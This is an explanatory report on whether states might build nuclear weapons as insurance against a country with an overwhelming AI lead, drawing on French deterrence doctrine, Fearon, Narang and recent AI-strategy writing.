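# Nuclear proliferation as a hedge against an AI-leading power

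## Nuclear weapons as insurance against a stronger power: the basic ideas

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. A large lead in artificial intelligence could become a new reason for it. An AI leader, as the term is used here, is a state whose lead in AI gives it, or is about to give it, a large military and economic advantage over all others. If no other country could match the leader's economy or armed forces, some might build nuclear weapons to limit what it could force them to do. The weapons would be a hedge, or insurance against a future that may never come.

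A rich country with a strong civilian nuclear industry and no bomb, such as Japan or South Korea, might rent its AI from companies in another country. Over a year or two, that other country could move ahead in research, then in manufacturing, then in weapons. The two countries may well be allies, but ministers in the weaker one would still have to ask what would stop the leader from setting the terms of their trade, choosing the weaker country's foreign policy or, at the extreme, taking its territory.

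An essay by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers much the same case for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and imagines a United States that produces 99 percent of world output. Most of its advice is non-military, such as hosting data centres, investing in the AI companies and keeping open the option of siding with China. The British institute Chatham House describes a simpler course, in which a middle power commits itself fully to either the United States or China in return for guaranteed access to AI. But Forethought's list also includes a secure nuclear force, for the leverage it gives. Of the countries the essay covers, only Britain and France have one, so the others would have to build it.

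Most writing on AI and nuclear deterrence concerns existing arsenals, chiefly those of the United States, Russia and China. Any case for a new arsenal has to be based on that work and on proliferation research that predates the worry about AI.

### What an AI lead would add

The argument usually starts with a feedback loop. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a small early lead that widens quickly once one side has automated AI research, because better AI then helps to produce better AI. The leader would turn the gap into an economic advantage, then an industrial one, and eventually a military one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists new kinds of weapon, devastating cyberattacks, and influence campaigns in other countries' politics as possible results. A writer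 for Lawfare pictures 100 million Alan Turings at work on an adversary's cyber defences. The most feared outcome is a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* defines as the ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

It is much less clear how much political control such technology would bring. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the United States had unquestioned technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both. The United States also had the atomic bomb several years before the Soviet Union and did not use that monopoly to attack.

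### Deterrence, compellence and the ceiling on coercion

Coercion means using threats to make another state act, or hold back, against its will. Strategists since the economist Thomas Schelling have divided it into deterrence and compellence. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2025), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, gives the standard distinction. Deterrence aims to prevent an action and so preserve the status quo, while compellence aims to force an action and so change it. In the case above, the AI leader is trying to compel the weaker state, which wants to deter the leader from carrying out whatever threat backs its demand.

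Deterrence can work by denial, which convinces the challenger that it would fail, or by punishment, which convinces it that retaliation would outweigh the gains. A country far behind in technology has little hope of deterring an AI leader by denial, but nuclear weapons let it threaten punishment on a scale that nothing else matches. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) sets three conditions for success: the defender must be able to do what it threatens, there must be some chance that it would do it, and the challenger must believe that it will escape the punishment if it holds back. The second condition is usually the hardest for nuclear threats to meet, because carrying one out could be suicidal.

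Nuclear weapons seem to put a ceiling on coercion, though they do not end it. The ceiling is the level of demand above which a nuclear-armed target might retaliate, so the stronger state does not press further. Winter-Levy, who calls this an upper bound, writes that disputes between nuclear-armed states depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy, for example, is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russia regards as vital.

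Nuclear weapons limit what a rival can demand, but they do not block demands below that limit. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none. As Fuhrmann observes, a threat of nuclear retaliation over distant islands is easy to dismiss. An AI leader that raised the price of its models, or refused to sell them, would pose a far smaller challenge than Argentina did. A bomb insures against invasion, dismemberment and the forced removal of a government, but it probably does little for a country that has become poor and irrelevant.

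### Second strike, counterforce and extended deterrence

The ceiling depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. A second strike is nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, calls a secure second-strike capability the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. A first strike makes no sense if enough weapons would survive it to inflict unacceptable damage in return. States protect their weapons by burying them in hardened silos, driving them around on trucks or hiding them in submarines.

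A counterforce attack is meant to remove an opponent's ability to retaliate by targeting its nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. It could destroy every weapon at once, or cut the links between leaders and launch crews so that no order gets through. Missile defence might then stop the few missiles that the attack missed. Hopes and fears about AI in this field are largely about whether it could make this combination reliable enough for a leader to risk losing cities if it failed.

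Most rich states without nuclear weapons have relied on an ally's. Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered or began bomb programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s, and American guarantees were crucial in dissuading allies from going further, according to *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026). The promise has always been hard to believe, because the guarantor would have to risk its own survival by joining a war that otherwise threatens only the ally's. The United States stationed troops in allied countries partly so that it could not stay out of such a war.

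If the United States is the AI leader, the country that protects Japan or Germany is also the one they fear could coerce them, and the American nuclear umbrella offers no protection against American demands. Cold War planners did not face this difficulty in this form. This is an untested inference from the structure of alliances, but similar friction already exists without AI. Van Hooft lists the Trump administration's threat to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, among the acts that have damaged American credibility.

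### From latent capability to a survivable arsenal

At the level of policy, a bomb programme has four parts: fissile material, the enriched uranium or separated plutonium that goes into every nuclear weapon; the weapon itself; a delivery system, usually a missile or an aircraft; and a command system that lets only the state's leaders order a launch. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material, both as a constraint and as a warning sign, because its production is easier to observe than the final work on a weapon. Delivery may be less of an obstacle than it once was. Several European and Asian states are buying long-range conventional missiles, and van Hooft expects this to leave them close to having the delivery systems they would need.

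A country has nuclear latency if it has not built nuclear weapons but could do so fairly quickly. Breakout is the move from latency to making a weapon. Japan is the standard example of a latent country. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could have a crude device within a year. Fuhrmann notes that some other analysts say two years and others say less than six months.

Latency can itself deter. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would arm with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that the choice lay mainly with foreigners. Fuhrmann identifies three ways latency can deter. A state can threaten to acquire the bomb, which many governments would dislike enough to avoid provoking. It can threaten to build one during a war and use it in that war. Or it can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. He thinks all three sometimes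 work but face serious obstacles. The threat to build a bomb during a war looks especially weak against an AI leader, which might be able to win before the bomb was ready.

Breakout alone does not give a country a second-strike capability. A country with three warheads at one airbase has nuclear weapons, but a surprise attack could destroy them all. To build an arsenal that would survive such an attack, it needs more weapons, places to hide them, and communications that keep working under fire. Many loose claims about how fast a country could "go nuclear" refer only to the first device.

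### The treaty and the nine nuclear-armed states

Most states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 as non-nuclear members, promising not to acquire the bomb. In return, the nuclear powers are to move towards disarmament. The treaty also protects access to civilian nuclear technology, so a member can become latent without breaking the rules, and it allows members to withdraw. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance by visiting declared civilian sites, reading operating records and installing seals and cameras. This system largely missed a big secret programme in Iraq, which came to light in 1991. The agency then gained broader powers in the states that agreed to them, as Allison and Herzog recount.

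Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the first five as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of the usable warheads, and North Korea may have around 60 warheads. In May 2026 the treaty's members ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed final document, and SIPRI sees growing evidence that the nuclear powers are abandoning their commitment under the treaty to pursue disarmament.

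### Hedging, sprinting and hiding

Research on proliferation used to focus mostly on why states want nuclear weapons. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) examines how states pursue them and identifies four strategies. A hedger builds up its technical capability, usually under cover of a civilian programme, and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A sprinter openly develops nuclear weapons as fast as it can. A hider works in secret and hopes to reveal only a finished arsenal. The fourth strategy, sheltered pursuit, depends on a major power that tolerates the programme because it needs the state for something else, as the United States tolerated Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

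Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* later divided hedging into three types, which Shaw (2022) summarizes in a review of the book, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. Technical hedgers face no acute threat and merely keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Insurance hedgers face a threat but have a great power's guarantee, and they prepare to build weapons in case that guarantee fails; Japan is the model case. Hard hedgers have no such guarantee and lack only domestic agreement to build weapons.

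The word "hedge" can mislead here because, for Narang, hedging stops when a state decides to build nuclear weapons. In the ordinary sense of insurance, a finished arsenal is as much a hedge as a latent capability, and a better one if it works. So a country that builds weapons because it fears an AI leader is still hedging in the ordinary sense, though no longer in Narang's.

In Narang's scheme, sprinting suits states so large or advanced that nobody can stop them. A state that fears an AI leader is by definition not in that position. It would have to hide its program, expecting what Narang calls "a violent fate if discovered", or find shelter with the leader's main rival. Shaw reports that Narang expects many future proliferators to hide. Van Hooft, writing about American allies today, doubts that many will sprint and expects more of them to make technical preparations and wait.

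### The five links

For nuclear weapons to work as insurance against an AI leader, five things must all go right.

1. The state wants a bomb. Its leaders must fear the AI leader more than they fear the costs of going nuclear, and carry enough of the country with them.
2. It finishes in time. The limit is the takeoff window, the time between the first clear signs that one state's AI lead is becoming overwhelming and the point at which it is. Iraq began a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped for a weapon by April 1991; by the end of February, Fuhrmann recounts, an American-led coalition had already driven its army out of Kuwait.
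3. It escapes detection or attack. While others know or suspect that a state is building a bomb and it cannot yet retaliate with one, it is in a window of vulnerability. That is when a rival has most reason to launch a preventive attack, one that aims to stop a capability before it exists.
4. It withstands pressure, which could include sanctions, the loss of an alliance, or a cut-off from the leader's AI.
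5. It fields an arsenal that survives a first strike, including one that uses the leader's best AI.

Even if each of the five links is fairly likely to hold, the whole chain may be unlikely to. If each had a four-in-five chance of holding, and the chances were independent, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only illustrative, and the links are certainly not independent. A faster programme is usually more visible. A state that starts before the AI lead is obvious gains time but has a weaker case to put to its own voters. On the other hand, a latent capability may make the AI-leading power somewhat more cautious even if the state never builds a weapon.

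The three main views of the subject differ over which step of the strategy would fail. Some think a small arsenal would restrain an AI leader, because the leader could never be sure of destroying every weapon. Their argument is weakest on whether a country could finish its weapons in time and without being detected. Opponents expect that even a finished arsenal would fail to restrain the leader. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats small nuclear powers as the easiest to disarm or outlast, and a newcomer would be the smallest of all. Others doubt that most of the countries with reason to fear an AI leader would decide to build weapons at all.

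## View one: a small arsenal would limit what an AI leader could demand

People who hold this view expect a fairly modest nuclear force to stop even a far superior AI leader from invading its owner or overthrowing its government. The weaker state would only need to be able to destroy some of the leader's cities, even if it lagged behind in everything else. French strategists developed this reasoning in the 1950s and 1960s, when France faced a Soviet Union it could not hope to match, and called it deterrence of the strong by the weak.

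### Damage greater than the prize

On 2 April 1956 Pierre-Marie Gallois, a French air force colonel, discussed nuclear strategy with Charles de Gaulle, who was then out of office. De Gaulle concluded that France needed only enough force to tear an arm off an aggressor. He returned to power in 1958 and argued publicly in 1964 that a man or a country can die only once, so an enemy that expects a mortal wound gains nothing from having more bombs than its victim.

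Gallois argued in his 1960 book on nuclear strategy that a small force had to be able to cause enough destruction to at least cancel what the attacker hoped to gain. Under this principle, called proportional deterrence, the size of the force depends on what the country is worth to an attacker, so a medium-sized country needs a smaller force than a large one. General André Beaufre, another of the main French strategists, soon argued that the losses had to be out of all proportion to the gain, and de Gaulle adopted this stricter standard. Lucien Poirier, an army officer who helped write the doctrine, thought the losses also had to come all at once, because a small power's threat would not deter an enemy who expected to take them a few at a time.

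In symbols, an attack does not pay if

q × D > V

where q is the chance that the victim launches a retaliatory strike and that it arrives, D is the damage it would do, and V is what the attacker would gain. An attacker that stays at home wins and loses nothing. One that attacks wins V, but on average it must expect to lose q × D. The formula is a simplification. It leaves out the ordinary costs of war, and it treats leaders as gamblers who care only about averages. Most leaders probably dread the loss of a capital city more than an average would suggest, which helps the weaker side.

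Suppose an AI leader values control of a smaller country at $2 trillion, and would count the destruction of several of its own large cities as a $40 trillion loss. Attacking the country would stop being worthwhile once the chance of losing those cities rose above 5 percent, because 5 percent of $40 trillion is $2 trillion.

| Chance of retaliation (q) | Expected damage (q × D) | Against a prize of $2 trillion |
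|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 trillion | Ten times the prize |
| 10% | $4 trillion | Twice the prize |
| 5% | $2 trillion | Equal to the prize |
| 2% | $0.8 trillion | Less than half the prize, so the attack pays |

Gallois had the upper rows in mind. He thought the penalty was so enormous that even a slight chance of it would deter the leader. But q combines two of the leader's estimates. It is the chance that a weapon would survive the leader's first strike and get through, multiplied by the chance that the victim's government would give the order. If the leader puts each chance at one in five, q is only 4 percent and the threat fails. If either rises to three in ten, q is 6 percent and the threat works. Small changes in what the leader believes can therefore decide whether the threat works, and neither government can measure those beliefs.

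Even Gallois did not expect nuclear weapons to end all conflict. *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him crediting the balance of terror with preserving the great powers' territory and, "to a certain degree", respect for their vital interests. That protection is close to what this report calls a ceiling on coercion.

De Gaulle also wanted a force that could strike in any direction. In May 1962 he said it was aimed at "abusive protectors" as well as at adversaries, as Pelopidas and Philippe recount in *Unfit for purpose*, a study of the early French arsenal. The protector he meant was the United States, and a government in Tokyo or Berlin might see it the same way if it came to fear an American AI lead.

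### How much France thought was enough

De Gaulle spoke in 1961 of being able to destroy 20 Soviet cities, and Gallois usually mentioned about 30. Their estimates of the necessary death toll varied more. At various times within a few months in 1962 and 1963, de Gaulle told his ministers that France must be able to kill a quarter of the Russian population, half of it, or as many Russians as there were French people. Pelopidas and Philippe convert these remarks into a range of 30 to 60 million people, with France's population of 48 million in between.

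The first French force fell far short of this. It consisted of 36 Mirage IV bombers, which entered service from 1964 and carried one bomb each. Pelopidas and Philippe estimate that one of those bombs would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a large Soviet city. Even if every bomber had got through and killed the maximum number, the total would have been under 5 million. Poirier's own figure for 1970 was much higher, at 14 to 18 million, but he gave the mission only an even chance of success. The bombers could not reach Moscow even after refuelling in the air. In 1959 the air force staff had calculated that France would need at least 316 bombers to get past Soviet air defences without allied help, and had planned instead for about 40 that would attack alongside the Americans and the British.

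France did not meet its own standard until about 1981, twenty-one years after its first nuclear test. By then it had missile submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, with 118 usable warheads among them, most with a yield of about a megaton. These could have struck about 50 Soviet cities, which held about 46 million people and 40 to 50 percent of Soviet industry. Pelopidas and Philippe date a credible force to 1974 at the earliest, when a third missile submarine let France keep one at sea at all times.

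What France called a sufficient force was small only in comparison with the superpowers' arsenals. Building it took an advanced industrial country two decades, while an ally protected it. A state that needed to threaten fewer cities could manage with less, and French planners may have asked for more than they needed to deter an attack. The Soviet Union never attacked France while the French force was still weak, but it also had to consider American forces in Europe, so this is poor evidence that a weaker force would be enough.

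### Aron, McNamara and the charge of suicide

In July 1959 Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the French atomic energy commission, wrote to warn de Gaulle that a small arsenal could create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". He pointed out that a few tens of hydrogen bombs could wipe out France, so it would be national suicide for France to use its own weapons first.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the same charge publicly in *The No-Cities Doctrine* (1962), a speech to graduating students at the University of Michigan. He argued that a weak national force aimed at cities would probably fail even to deter. A major opponent could find ways to counter it, and would have a reason to strike first if it thought an ally might use the force independently. Firing at the cities of a great nuclear power would be "tantamount to suicide", while firing at military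 targets would hardly affect the war. He called such forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". McNamara had an interest in this conclusion because he wanted all the alliance's nuclear weapons under central direction, which in practice meant American direction, but his objections do not depend on that motive.

Raymond Aron, a political scientist, became the doctrine's best-known critic in France. He thought the French force was too vulnerable, and the damage it could do too limited, for anyone to believe it could deter the Soviet Union by itself. He came to describe Gallois's theories as a "logical delirium". But he still thought the weapons could add to the alliance's security, and he saw them as insurance against an unpredictable diplomatic future, which is a hedge in the ordinary sense.

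Gallois and de Gaulle replied that the American guarantee was open to the same charge of suicide. If France would hesitate to risk destruction in its own defense, they argued, the United States would surely hesitate longer to risk it for France. Gallois concluded that nuclear weapons had made alliances obsolete and not credible, which was almost exactly what McNamara had said of small arsenals. Their argument is a good reason to doubt an ally's promise, but it does not make a country's own threat more believable, and it is possible that neither is credible.

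A second French answer is stronger. A great power fighting far from home can give something up and survive, but France, as Gallois put it, "has nothing to cede that would not be herself". A government facing the end of its country may launch a nuclear strike that it would never launch over a province. Some French strategists added that Moscow might not destroy France even after a French strike, because it would want to take the country intact. But an attacker that leaves the cities standing and offers tolerable terms also gives the defender more to lose by striking. The American scholar Robert Lieber doubted that anyone would believe a French leader after de Gaulle who claimed to prefer annihilation to surrender.

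Beaufre defended the force differently. He thought a third nuclear power in the Western alliance made the Soviet Union's calculations harder, because Moscow could not rely on American caution alone. Gallois also argued that French retaliation would cripple one superpower in its contest with the other. Both arguments depend on a second superpower, and de Gaulle counted on one too. In a note of May 1963, he wrote that a French strike might lead the Americans to use their own weapons, which he called the only really effective defence of continental Europe. That January, he had told a minister that France was now as formidable as a man walking through a gunpowder magazine with a lighter.

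This makes France an awkward precedent for a state that would face an AI leader alone. Pelopidas and Philippe found that allies and adversaries alike doubted the early French force, and that its most plausible use was to drag in the United States. They also report that when President Georges Pompidou visited the Soviet nuclear command in 1970, Leonid Brezhnev apparently invited him to turn a launch key and then told him, "You have just destroyed France". If the AI leader were the United States, a Japanese or German bomb would have no American arsenal behind it. China or Russia might back it instead, but probably on their own terms.

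### Auctions instead of wrestling matches

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest AI-era case for this view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) broadly, for anything from today's systems to machines far more capable than people. He starts from Schelling's view that nuclear weapons were revolutionary less for their power than because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army.

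Fearon argues that war between major powers before 1945 was like a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, while war between nuclear-armed states is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one, even after losing on the conventional battlefield. A bigger economy used to buy bigger forces and so the power to conquer, but Fearon argues that this no longer works against a country with "minimally adequate nuclear capability". An AI leader might quadruple its economic output without becoming any more able to conquer such a country.

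Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either. In an earlier age it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon thinks its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. Its ruling family cares more about staying in power than any outsider cares about removing it, and he thinks the vast American advantage in warheads has not helped Washington stop its weapons programme.

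Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also use North Korea as an example in their interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy points out that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can do little to coerce it on matters it regards as vital. He accepts that AI could produce forms of pressure that bypass nuclear weapons. But he describes the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear-armed opponents as very mixed, and he expects there to be a limit on how far such opponents can be coerced as long as they can still retaliate.

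North Korea is an imperfect example because it can threaten terrible damage without nuclear weapons. As Fearon notes, Seoul is so close to the border that a conventional missile barrage would endanger it. This makes it hard to say how much of the North's present security comes from the bomb. A country such as Germany or Japan could not make a comparable threat against the United States with conventional weapons. It would have to rely entirely on its nuclear weapons, which would need intercontinental range if American cities were the target.

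Fearon does not think that AI will restore the wrestling match. That would require the leader to have a first strike that left nothing to retaliate with, or a nearly perfect defence. For either to work, thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, with no realistic rehearsal, against an opponent free to add decoys or change its methods. These arguments concern keeping q above the threshold, and they are most persuasive for countries that already have well-hidden forces, a condition Fearon himself repeatedly states. It is harder to say what "minimally adequate" would mean for a country with its first ten warheads.

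Winter-Levy describes a dispute among nuclear strategists. Most academics think that if even a tenth of a large arsenal got through, no sane leader would call the result a victory. American policy has long assumed instead that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that reducing the number is worth a great effort. The second belief is more dangerous for states with small arsenals. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of a force of 300 warheads would leave 30. The same attack on a force of ten would leave one, and a missile defence that was useless against 30 might stop it.

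The speed of AI progress matters too. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into military advantage with how fast other states can adapt their forces. If they adapt too slowly, their weapons will be exposed for periods, and they may not know it, because better analysis of existing intelligence leaves few visible traces. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the whole assessment. The first view is therefore strongest if AI advances over years and the arsenal already exists when the leading power pulls ahead.

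Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure than Fearon that deterrence will survive. They agree with him that if it does, a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory, though it would lose much of its power to police the world. If deterrence failed, the one state with a working arsenal could demand tribute from the others or annex large parts of the globe. They also consider how frightened governments might try to keep their threats believable, either by giving more officers the authority to launch or by building a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Gallois, too, wanted retaliation to be automatic. A dead hand addresses the objection that retaliating would be suicide, because no leader could lose his nerve at the last moment, but it greatly increases the risk of a war that nobody ordered.

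### From a ceiling to a new arsenal

Even if a bomb limits how far a state can be coerced, it does not follow that states without one will build it. Their leaders would also have to want the bomb, be able to finish it in time and have no easier alternative that would work. Fearon's chapter could be right even if none of these conditions held.

Fearon expects AGI to make nuclear, or at least radiological, weapons easier to acquire, but he does not suggest that fear of an AI leader would drive demand for them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani write about states that already have the bomb, as do Goldstein and Salib for the most part. Forethought goes a little further by including a secure nuclear force in its mostly non-military advice to middle powers.

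This step was more common during the Cold War. De Gaulle held that a country without nuclear weapons could have no independence, because it would have to defer to whichever power protected it. The same reasoning applies to any country, and Gallois accepted that implication. He was an early defender of the idea that more nuclear states might make the world safer, and Baghdad invited him to lecture. McNamara warned that one more national nuclear force would encourage others.

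In the AI debate, the full argument appears mainly in informal online discussions. Participants argue that powerful weapons with automatic triggers would cost a middle power much less than building its own AI industry, and that joining a coalition against the leader would itself mean giving up some sovereignty. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by cost estimates or examples. The forecast of a wave of new arsenals is therefore a natural inference from deterrence theory, but the theorists most often cited in support of it have not made that inference themselves.

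### A leader that wants no checks on its power

Proportional deterrence depends on V, the value of the prize to the attacker, being small. The Soviet Union would have lost far more from the destruction of Moscow and a few dozen other cities than it could have gained by conquering France. An AI leader might stand to gain more than one country. If it believed that it could make its supremacy permanent by removing every state able to resist it, V would include the value of that supremacy.

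In the earlier example, with D still at $40 trillion, suppose the leader values removing this last obstacle at $30 trillion. The chance of retaliation needed to deter it then rises from 5 percent to 75 percent. If it values a permanent and unchallenged position at more than $40 trillion, even certain retaliation would not deter it, and the small state can restore deterrence only by threatening greater damage. The auction changes too, because in Fearon's account the weaker side wins by caring more, and a leader convinced that its survival depended on having no armed rivals might care just as much. Fear could have the same effect as ambition, since a new arsenal in hostile hands is a future danger, and an attacker would gain partly by removing it early.

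This objection is serious but easy to overstate. Disarming a small state would bring the leader world supremacy, and with it the full value of V, only if that state were the last holdout. A newcomer is unlikely to be, since Russia and China, for instance, would still have their arsenals. A leader with a growing advantage would also have little reason to risk several cities this year if better sensors and defences might lower the risk next year. That protects the small state for now, but deterrence has to keep working against a steadily improving opponent. Fearon doubts that many leaders would ever see enough political gain in a first strike to justify the gamble. Winter-Levy makes the related point that leaders know what a nuclear war looks like, whereas a world in which one country has won the AI race is much harder to imagine, for the winner as well as the losers.

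### Demands below the ceiling

The other weakness is probably more important. A smaller demand lowers q as well as V, so the condition q × D > V may not be easier to meet. Everyone knows that a government that might launch to prevent an occupation would not launch over a trade agreement.

Diploweb's *Nuclear deterrence* argues that an opponent can try to get around deterrence because it must be proportional to the stakes. Perrin had warned de Gaulle of this in 1959, writing that atomic weapons were useless in secondary wars, even for resisting outside pressure. His example was Britain at Suez. Britain had tested its first bomb in 1952, and four years later American pressure helped force it to abandon its invasion of Egypt. Because the pressure came from an ally, Suez is a closer precedent for coercion by an American AI leader than most Cold War crises are. Aron similarly concluded from Suez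 that atomic weapons would not be enough to give Britain or France back their former power.

Goldstein and Salib expect an AI superpower to be much better at winning proxy wars, and therefore more willing to start them, even if it would not risk invading a nuclear-armed state. They point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. Fearon makes a similar exception for marginal territory, which an AI leader might seize from a nuclear-armed country that did not care enough about it to escalate. Most of what an AI leader would want from Japan or Germany would be even less drastic, such as control over their data centres or a ban on their own AI research.

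French planners tried to close this gap by leaving the boundary of France's "vital interests" vague, so that an opponent could not safely go right up to it. In the 1970s they also developed the idea of a "final warning", a single limited strike with short-range weapons to show an opponent that it had crossed the boundary and that its cities would be next. Both measures were meant for Soviet armies advancing across Germany and have no obvious use against a country that threatens to switch off a rival's access to its AI models.

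An AI leader could also divide a large demand into small ones. Suppose one concession is worth $100 billion to the leader and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear retaliation. With D at $40 trillion, the expected damage is $40 billion, so the leader gains by making the demand. Twenty such concessions would bring the leader $2 trillion, the full value of conquering the country in the earlier example.

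## View two: a small, late arsenal would not hold against an AI leader

Some writers make two arguments against the hedge. An AI leader could collect concessions one at a time, without ever testing whether the weaker country's bomb worked. The weapons would also lose value every year, because the leader would keep getting better at finding them, destroying them and shooting down any that were left. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest prediction of this kind in 2024, writing that the leader's military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Others are less certain that large arsenals would fail, but they expect small ones to.

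### Deterrents that only buy time

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that intercontinental missiles, hydrogen bombs and missiles with several warheads each threatened to upset the Cold War balance, but arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. It considers what would have happened if the United States had fielded a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have had a strong reason to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces, and Moscow a strong reason to strike first. An AI leader that automated its weapons research could open gaps like this repeatedly.

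On this account, an arsenal makes the leader unsure that an attack would succeed, which gives the arsenal's owner some time. The owner has to use that time to build more weapons, protect them better and make its communications sturdier, which gives it more time in turn. The cycle continues only if the owner can improve its forces about as fast as the leader improves its means of attack, and the author thinks that requires the owner to have advanced AI too.

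The author therefore expects China to keep its deterrent even if the United States wins the AI race, because China has its own AI industry. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI. It might fall so far behind economically that it would have little left except the "binary and unreliable influence of nuclear weapons". The smaller nuclear states are in a worse position. They have fewer warheads for a missile shield to stop and fewer kinds of launcher, and most are less self-reliant. North Korea, for example, depends on China for coal and food. A new nuclear state such as Germany or South Korea would begin with the same military weaknesses. It would be richer and technically stronger than North Korea, but it would also depend more on trade, and possibly on the leader's own AI.

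Even the United States renews its nuclear forces slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), it began building the first of its Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031 and keep the class in service until late in the century. A thought experiment from OpenAI supposes that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve submarines first went on patrol, the science would be fifty years ahead of where it was expected to be when the fleet was due to retire. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast, but at that pace a force could become obsolete while its owner was still building it.

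*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that helps to show what such a decline would do. A first strike pays if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where V is the value of the prize and D is the damage from retaliation, as before. The chance that the strike removes the whole arsenal is π, and I is the cost of mounting it. Suppose that D is still $40 trillion and that I is small enough to ignore. If π is 80 percent, the leader should attack only for a prize worth more than $10 trillion. At 95 percent the threshold falls to about $2.1 trillion, and at 99 percent to about $400 billion. A country worth $2 trillion to the leader would be safe in the first case, barely safe in the second and exposed in the third, without having lost a single warhead.

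D could shrink as well. In a reply to a reader, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a government whose industry runs without human workers has less practical need to protect its citizens and might take more risks with their lives. It still predicts that a democratic United States would want near certainty before attacking a nuclear power.

### The price of one more missile

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the argument an economic basis in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He thinks that cost, rather than physics, has made disarming strikes infeasible. He relies mainly on the cost-exchange ratio, which Cold War strategists used in debates over missile defence. It compares what one side must spend to neutralise an additional weapon with what the weapon cost the other side.

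In his illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a state can build missiles for a tenth of what a richer opponent must spend to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would reverse, and the AI leader could counter each dollar spent on new missiles with ten cents of interceptors.

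Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. The example needs a hundredfold cut; a tenfold one would only bring the two sides level.

| Price of an interceptor | Fall in price | Leader's cost to cancel $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | $10 |
| $1 million | Tenfold | $1 |
| $100,000 | Hundredfold | $0.10 |

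He bases some of his inputs on evidence. He takes spending figures for two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, from their financial filings. The companies put 28 to 48 percent of their spending into research and development and another 21 or 22 percent into sales and administration. Most of that spending is for desk work. He also cites a 2021 index by Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. But exposure measures where AI might change the work, and is weak evidence of how much money it would save.

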